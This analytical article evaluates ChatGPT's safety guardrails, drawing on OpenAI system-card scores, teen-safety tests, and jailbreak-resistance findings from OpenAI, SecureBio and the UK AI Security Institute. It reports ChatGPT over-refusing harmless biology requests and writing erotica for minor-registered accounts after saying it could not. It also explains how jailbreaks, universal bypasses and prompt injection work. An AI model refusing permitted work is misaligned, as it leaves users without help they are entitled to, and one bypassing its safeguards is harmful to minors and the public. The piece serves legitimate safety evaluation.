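GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore and sexual content when OpenAI released it in May 2026. An update the same month raised its score on sexual content from 0.836 to 0.989, but Sol then lost some of that gain. OpenAI doesn't explain these changes. They suggest that the company can repair a weakness within weeks, but that the repair doesn't automatically carry over to the next model. Luna outscored the more capable Sol on gore and both sexual categories, so greater ability doesn't guarantee better compliance.

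OpenAI's measurements change too. GPT-5.5 Instant appears in both the May and August cards with different scores.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant in the May card | GPT-5.5 Instant in the August card |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.913 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.810 | 0.829 |
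| Hate | 0.827 | 1.000 |

OpenAI attributes such differences to revised policies, graders and datasets, and to some random variation. Only scores from the same table are safe to compare, because comparing the hate score from May with another model's August score would mostly measure a change in the test.

OpenAI was already using its additional filter against graphic erotic material in May, so the filter has covered this weakness for more than one model. Neither card names an equivalent filter for gore for adults, so adults probably see more of the model's mistakes with gore than with erotica.

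#### The GPT-6 models

ChatGPT no longer uses the August models for ordinary chats. In October 2026, OpenAI began moving paying users to GPT-6 Sol and everyone else to GPT-6 Luna, the Free Press Journal reported. According to OpenAI, the two perform about as well on the Production Benchmarks as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Sol scored lower on extremism and GPT-6 Luna scored lower on sexual content involving minors, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both models improved significantly on a test that combines erotic requests with images.

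OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety test. The company also reports large gains on conversations about violence in which no single message reveals the user's intention, so the model has to infer the danger from the whole conversation.

These results may be slightly out of date, because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and another for Luna dated 29 October.

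### Results for users under 18

OpenAI's August tests for teenagers also use difficult real cases, but the grader applies the stricter rules for users under 18.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
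| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |

Sol did better on sexual content here than in the general test, even though the rules for teenagers are stricter. A stricter rule may be easier to follow because it leaves the model less to judge, but the two tests use different conversations, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

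OpenAI describes the differences from GPT-5.5 as statistically insignificant. If that includes the 17-point gain on eating disorders, the test sets are probably small. Astra later scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

OpenAI ran Astra's tests with the protections for teenagers already in place. The scores therefore measure how the model behaves when the system treats the user as a minor, and don't cover teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults.

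### What outside tests found

#### Erotica on accounts registered to minors

In April 2025, journalists at the American technology news site TechCrunch created ChatGPT accounts with registered ages between 13 and 17. The Hungarian news site Index recounts their results in *A ChatGPT szexuális fantáziákról beszélgetett kiskorúakkal* (2025). After a few messages, ChatGPT began writing erotic stories, and it sometimes asked what kinds of roleplay the user wanted. Occasionally it warned that it couldn't produce explicit content but then continued with the fantasy. OpenAI acknowledged that this was a fault and a breach of its policy, and said it was working on a fix.

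ChatGPT refused only once, after a tester mentioned in the conversation that the user was under 18. This suggests that the model could apply the rule when the user's age came up in the conversation, but that the age on the account had little or no effect on its answers. More refusal training alone might not have fixed this problem. TechCrunch suspected that the model also failed because OpenAI had made GPT-4o more permissive that February.

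#### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens was much larger. Its researchers posed as teenagers and tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch, and experts including child psychiatrists reviewed the answers. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that the refusal of sexual roleplay worked. This agrees with OpenAI's high scores for sexual content and suggests an improvement since the 2025 fault.

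Most of the failures concerned what ChatGPT should do beyond refusing. The researchers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Bonifacic reports that the earlier version gave a hotline number in 33% of these cases and ChatGPT for Teens in 23%. The share of answers recommending a specific medical or mental-health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%.

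OpenAI's score of 0.987 for self-harm is compatible with these results, because a reply can contain no disallowed content and still leave out a hotline number that a psychiatrist would consider essential. Whether OpenAI's grader would fail such a reply depends on how the policy treats omissions.

Common Sense Media also linked about a dozen new teen accounts to parents' accounts and spent up to an hour on each discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The parents received no alerts during these conversations. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that only much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts.

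OpenAI called the testing flawed because much of it may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. It told Engadget that alerts may not work until a few hours after a parent links an account. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the researchers replied that they had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features had fully launched. Both statements could be true, since a feature can be available to everyone and still take hours to start on a new account. The objection hardly applies to the missing hotline numbers, which don't depend on a parent linking an account.

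In 2025, the age registered on a ChatGPT account had little effect, but stating an age in the conversation produced a refusal. In 2026, the registered age brought the right protections, but accounts registered to adults did not switch to the under-18 version when testers said they were 13, even though ChatGPT acknowledged their age. A 13-year-old who signs up with a false date of birth could therefore keep the adult version after admitting their real age. OpenAI's scores for teenagers don't measure this, because those tests begin with the age already settled.

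The organisation is not entirely neutral, because it sponsored a California law on chatbot safety and measured ChatGPT against some of the law's requirements. But the institute that ran the test has a competing interest, since it receives part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation.

### Refusing harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, OpenAI gives the model harmless requests and has the autograder check whether it complied. The company calls this score "not_overrefuse".

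The August table of disallowed content has no matching column for over-refusal. Sol's lower score on gore could mean that the model had become careless, or more willing to write violent scenes in general, including those that horror writers may legitimately request. Without a second score for harmless requests about violence, readers cannot tell how much each change contributed to the lower score.

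For Astra, OpenAI published a chart with both measures and claimed a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning that Astra did better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. According to OpenAI, Astra handles more harmful requests safely, refuses fewer harmless ones and adds fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats. OpenAI makes a similar claim for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All these claims rest on the company's own tests.

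The gain doesn't extend to every subject. OpenAI's biology tests measure both kinds of error, also without the system-level safeguards.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, answered safely | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Dual-use, answered safely | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| Harmless, not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.964 | 0.958 |

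Astra does better than GPT-5.5 Thinking in every row. It is also safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refuses 22 in 1,000 harmless requests, twice as many as Sol's 11. GPT-6 Luna refuses 42 in 1,000, almost four times as many as GPT-5.6 Luna, which also refused 11. OpenAI calls the increase for the two smaller GPT-6 models modest, and admits that some of Luna's success against jailbreaks may come from a broader tendency to refuse. Luna serves ChatGPT's free users, so it probably refuses many students who ask for help with ordinary biology homework, though OpenAI's test prompts may be more sensitive than their questions.

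The extra refusals are easier to justify on some subjects than on others. The share of severe biology requests that got an unsafe answer fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra. Many people would accept 11 more unnecessary refusals per 1,000 harmless questions in return for that drop, because such requests could contribute to a biological weapon. The same trade would be harder to defend for gore in fiction, where an unsafe answer usually does much less damage.

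An outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a larger weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model correctly answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The 99% almost matches OpenAI's own figure, but the refusal rate is far below OpenAI's safety score of 0.943 for severe requests. This may be partly because SecureBio counted refusals, while OpenAI counted all safe answers, including general replies that leave out the dangerous detail. The two organisations also used different prompts, so the gap doesn't show that either made an error. According to SecureBio, the best models refuse more than 90% of its high-risk prompts through a combination of training and system-level safeguards.

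#### Writers' complaints

Fiction writers have complained that ChatGPT refuses content that OpenAI's rules allow. In October 2025, Wilkins quoted a user of OpenAI's forum who said the filters had eased after the February revision of the Model Spec and then tightened again. The user said that ChatGPT had begun to replace sexual description with metaphor and stop at explicit scenes, and that this contradicted OpenAI's usage policy.

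The user was right about the Usage Policies, but the Model Spec is stricter about erotica. Declining the scene was probably an over-refusal if it belonged to a serious novel, but the model was following its rules if the user only wanted erotica. It's impossible to tell from one forum post which happened, or how many other writers had the same experience.

The over-refusal score can also miss problems like this use of metaphor. ChatGPT did write a scene, so a grader that checks only whether the model complied could count the answer as a success, even though the novelist would still have to rewrite it. To catch such cases, a grader would have to compare the scene with what the writer asked for and with what the policy allows in that kind of book.

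## How the guardrails hold against users who try to bypass them

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make the model give help it was trained to withhold. The user can reword a request, try again and learn from each refusal, so a guardrail that works well on ordinary requests may still fail.

ChatGPT's guardrails have become much harder to bypass, at least on the most dangerous subjects. But nobody has shown that any chatbot's guardrails can stop a determined expert. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, with some checks by private testers and the British government.

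### Why trained refusals leave gaps

Training can only cover a sample of the requests people might make. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible requests of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the examples in any training set. The model has to generalise from those examples to requests it wasn't trained on.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that even a model trained with a perfect learning signal can fail in unfamiliar situations. It cites research in which chatbots were more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. Many of these languages are spoken mainly in the Global South, so their speakers get weaker protection even when they aren't trying to bypass the guardrails.

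Closing a gap in the guardrails often means refusing more harmless requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that misuse is easier to defend against in subjects with few harmless applications. If so, violent and sexual writing should be among the harder subjects, because a permitted scene can be nearly identical to a disallowed one.

A more basic problem is that the model can't determine a user's intent from the question alone. If a locksmith and a burglar type the same question, and the model knows nothing else about them, it assigns the same probabilities to every possible answer, so training can't make it help one and refuse the other. Safe-completions avoid relying on intent, but a user can still combine individually harmless answers into something harmful. OpenAI includes this risk in its assessment of cyber risks, where the permitted steps might come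 from different sessions or accounts.

Long conversations make early warning signs easier to miss. A sentence that reveals a user's purpose might take up 25 of the first 100 tokens, but only 1 in 800 once the conversation reaches 20,000 tokens. The model doesn't weigh all tokens equally, so it may still act on the sentence, but much more text can now influence its reply. OpenAI therefore checks every reply in its simulated conversations about mental health, not only the last one. For Astra, it also tested a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations.

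### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

The simplest way to measure resistance is to give every model the same attacks. For Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other language models that it had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which the tested model refused to give unsafe help.

A fixed set of prompts makes comparisons easy, but it goes out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Like the Production Benchmarks, Astra's fixed set favours newer models, because its prompts come from attackers built to defeat older models.

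Adaptive tests more closely resemble what a determined user does, because the attacker reads each reply and adjusts its approach. OpenAI bases these attackers on internal red-teaming, in which it deliberately attacks its own system to find weaknesses. A grader then scores the model's replies on whether they could meaningfully facilitate harm.

OpenAI reports the adaptive results as a worst case. When $n$ attempts are allowed, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$. One unsafe reply in 100 attempts therefore counts as a failure, whereas an average would score it as 99% success.

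This measure depends heavily on the grader. If the grader wrongly marked 0.5% of safe replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, a perfect model would still fail about 39% of tests with 100 attempts ($1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$). For this reason, OpenAI expects the scores to vary more when more attempts are allowed, and it called its August results "directional rather than definitive". In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna performed about as well as recent predecessors, so newer models aren't always an improvement.

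### Why a small failure rate adds up

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of getting a disallowed answer, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one such answer in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If the guardrails fail in 1% of attempts, the chance that they hold through 100 attempts is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
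|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the failure rate falls to a tenth, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a real gain against someone typing by hand, but a smaller one against a program that can make thousands of attempts overnight, unless something else stops the program.

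Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If a model always answers one of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 99, its average failure rate is 1%. But repeating a request doesn't change whether the model answers it. Someone who wants one particular answer still has only a 1% chance of getting it after 100 attempts, so the formula greatly overstates the risk.

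Perhaps the formula more often understates it. An attacker learns from the replies, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. And an approach that has worked once will probably work again, because the model still has the same weakness.

OpenAI's action against accounts pulls the other way. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failed attempt carries a 5% risk that OpenAI closes the account. The attacker then has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, however patient they are:

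$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17.$$

The limit disappears if the attacker can open another account. OpenAI also describes its escalating reviews mainly for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a user who keeps asking for gore may face much less risk per attempt.

### Training against an automated attacker

Adversarial training means constructing attacks on a model and training it to handle them properly. Human red-teamers can supply the attacks, but OpenAI found that their work didn't keep pace with its models' abilities. It therefore trained a language model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in other models.

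IT Brief UK described GPT-Red's training as a repeated contest. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the reply and tries again until it finds a weakness. OpenAI trains the defending models at the same time to resist its attacks, so GPT-Red has to keep improving. The company used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs.

The defenders must also complete their original tasks, because otherwise the easiest way to win would be to refuse everything. GPT-6 Luna's extra refusals suggest that this requirement doesn't fully solve the problem.

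Many of GPT-Red's practice environments concern prompt injection, in which somebody attacks a user by planting instructions in a web page or file that the model reads on the user's behalf. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. OpenAI uses the same adversarial approach for both, and GPT-Red also produced prompts for the jailbreak tests.

In its textbook form, adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \in A}\ \ell(\theta;\, a, x)\Big].$$

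Here $x$ is a harmful request, $a$ is one way of presenting it, and $A$ is the set of presentations the attacker can find. The loss $\ell$ is high when a model with internal numbers $\theta$ gives harmful help. The attacker looks for the presentation with the highest loss, and training adjusts $\theta$ to lower that loss. This training does not cover presentations outside $A$, and ChatGPT's users are collectively far more inventive than one attacking model.

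The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "cat and mouse" game between developers and attackers. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

#### Testing with unfamiliar attackers

A model that has practised only against GPT-Red might learn to resist little besides GPT-Red's usual attacks, so half the prompts in Astra's fixed sets came from an attacker that had produced no training data. The attackers in the adaptive test were all new to the model too, and OpenAI says they were "quite different" from those in training. Astra still did better than earlier models, which is good evidence that its resistance generalises at least to some extent.

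It is harder to judge how well the guardrails hold against unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI built both groups of attackers, so they may share blind spots that an outsider wouldn't have. A combined score can also hide a difference between familiar and unfamiliar attackers. For example, a model that refused every prompt from the familiar attackers and 83% of those from the unfamiliar ones would average 91.5% across the two groups.

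### How GPT-6 Astra performed

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques aimed at robustness and says the improvement extends to longer interactions, where earlier models had more opportunity to go wrong.

Some of the gap between the two models probably exists because attackers had practised on Sol's generation. There is little doubt that Astra resists attacks better, because it also improved in the adaptive test, but the improvement may be a different size against attackers who practise on Astra. Refusal rates measured on Astra also don't apply to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which handle ChatGPT's everyday chats.

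OpenAI again tested the model without its classifiers, so an attack that succeeds in these tests might fail in ChatGPT. The test prompts also don't represent what real attackers try, so 91.5% isn't an estimate of the share of real attackers OpenAI stops.

The fixed sets cover biology, violence and cybersecurity but not sexual content, and OpenAI doesn't mention sexual content in describing the adaptive test. The nearest published evidence is in the tests for users under 18, which include some adversarial examples about sexual content and gore. But those tests apply the stricter rules for teenagers, so they provide little evidence of how ChatGPT responds to an adult who is determined to get erotica.

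This omission leaves much of the question about obscene content unanswered, though it is understandable because a successful cyberattack can do far more damage than an explicit story. Astra's cyber score can't answer the question either, since OpenAI put special effort into cyber robustness and may have put much less into blocking erotica.

#### Testing the whole system

OpenAI also attacked Astra with its other safeguards in place, concentrating on biology and cybersecurity. The company looked especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. These are more dangerous than a phrasing that happens to work for one request, because a user who finds one can get prohibited answers across a whole subject.

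The team first tested jailbreaks it already knew and found that the defences against them hadn't materially weakened. In OpenAI's benchmark, old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them didn't lead to a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw). The team also searched for new methods and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing.

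One part of this automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 23 years on a single chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. Many of the attackers could also read Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users can't see. Without that access, an outsider would probably take longer to find a weakness that required this much effort, but there are many outsiders and they have no deadline.

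Four private red-teaming organisations then tested the safeguards. OpenAI told them the stage at which the system had blocked an attack, so they could target likely weak points. None found a serious jailbreak. To count as serious, a jailbreak had to obtain help that the policies forbid and leave the model able to do the task well, since some bypasses also make its answers worse. Minor jailbreaks may still exist, as may serious ones that the testers missed.

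OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, the technique behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It says it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find one.

#### Harmful requests that need no jailbreak

Users don't need a bypass if the model answers a harmful request anyway. SecureBio tested Astra with the same kind of biology requests it had used on GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted both blocks and replies without substance as refusals.

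| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse, refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests, answered | 99% | 95.3% |

The share of high-risk requests that got a substantive answer roughly halved, from 33.8% to 17.1%, and some of the remaining answers may have been harmless general information. But Astra also turned away 4.7% of harmless requests instead of 1%.

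### What official testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has spent more time attacking chatbots' safeguards than most independent organisations. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get chatbots to give answers that break a company's policies. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

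The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, and the answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute cautions that getting a model to comply doesn't show how dangerous the result is, because a novice might not be able to use the answer.

However, the effort required had risen sharply. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Bypassing the second took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

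The factor of 40 compares two extremes in one of the best-defended subjects, so it is a poor guide to chatbots generally. The institute found that some recent systems could still be bypassed with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Bypassing a model outside biology was often much easier, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, put the time needed for a bypass at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

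More capable models weren't reliably safer. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences. This fits OpenAI's results, in which the smaller Luna sometimes followed the rules better than the more capable Sol.

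The institute's general findings don't name the systems it tested, but it has tested OpenAI's. OpenAI says the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in its safeguards. They included universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, found both by hand and automatically. OpenAI responded by fixing product faults, correcting how it enforced some policies and training its classifiers further. It used the institute's jailbreaks to measure whether the monitoring had improved.

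The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that developers across the field still can't fully prevent their systems from doing even well-known and obviously harmful things, such as giving instructions for committing crimes. It suggests that preventing some harms may require several layers of defence, because no single safeguard is reliable in every context.

According to the same report, attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. The supporting chart covers prompt injections, using figures that developers reported for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, so it is only indirect evidence about users who want ChatGPT to break its own rules. Both this report and the institute's predate the GPT-6 models, and neither shows whether Astra would have lasted longer than seven hours.

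### What a higher cost of bypass achieves

The two readings of this evidence are compatible. Bypassing the best-defended systems takes far more effort than it used to, but no system has yet proved impossible to bypass. How reassuring that extra effort is depends on what the attacker wants.

For biological weapons, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one reply that gets past one layer is less of a concern. If a project needed 20 forbidden answers, each with an independent 50% chance of getting through, the chance of obtaining all 20 would be about one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to universal jailbreaks, because the same method may unlock every answer, so OpenAI has good reason to concentrate on finding them.

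The argument doesn't apply to obscene content, because someone who wants a disallowed sexual story has everything they wanted once the model writes it. Fraud is in between, since one convincing letter may be enough for a small swindle, but a large swindle needs more help.

Sharing can also undo the increase in effort needed to find a jailbreak. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per person. The protection then depends on how quickly OpenAI notices and closes the gap. It can do so for everyone at once because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, whereas a developer that has published a model's internal numbers can't take them back. OpenAI has a team that responds to newly found jailbreaks around the clock, and it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating them. It hasn't said how long a fix typically takes.

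The UK AI Security Institute sees delay as the main value of strong safeguards. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so a dangerous ability that only a few well-defended systems have today will eventually be available in poorly defended ones. Guardrails on the leading systems give governments and others time to prepare. This argument makes sense for help with pathogens or cyberattacks but is weaker for erotica and gore, which people can already find elsewhere. For that material, the practical test is whether ChatGPT produces it for users who don't want to see it or are too young.
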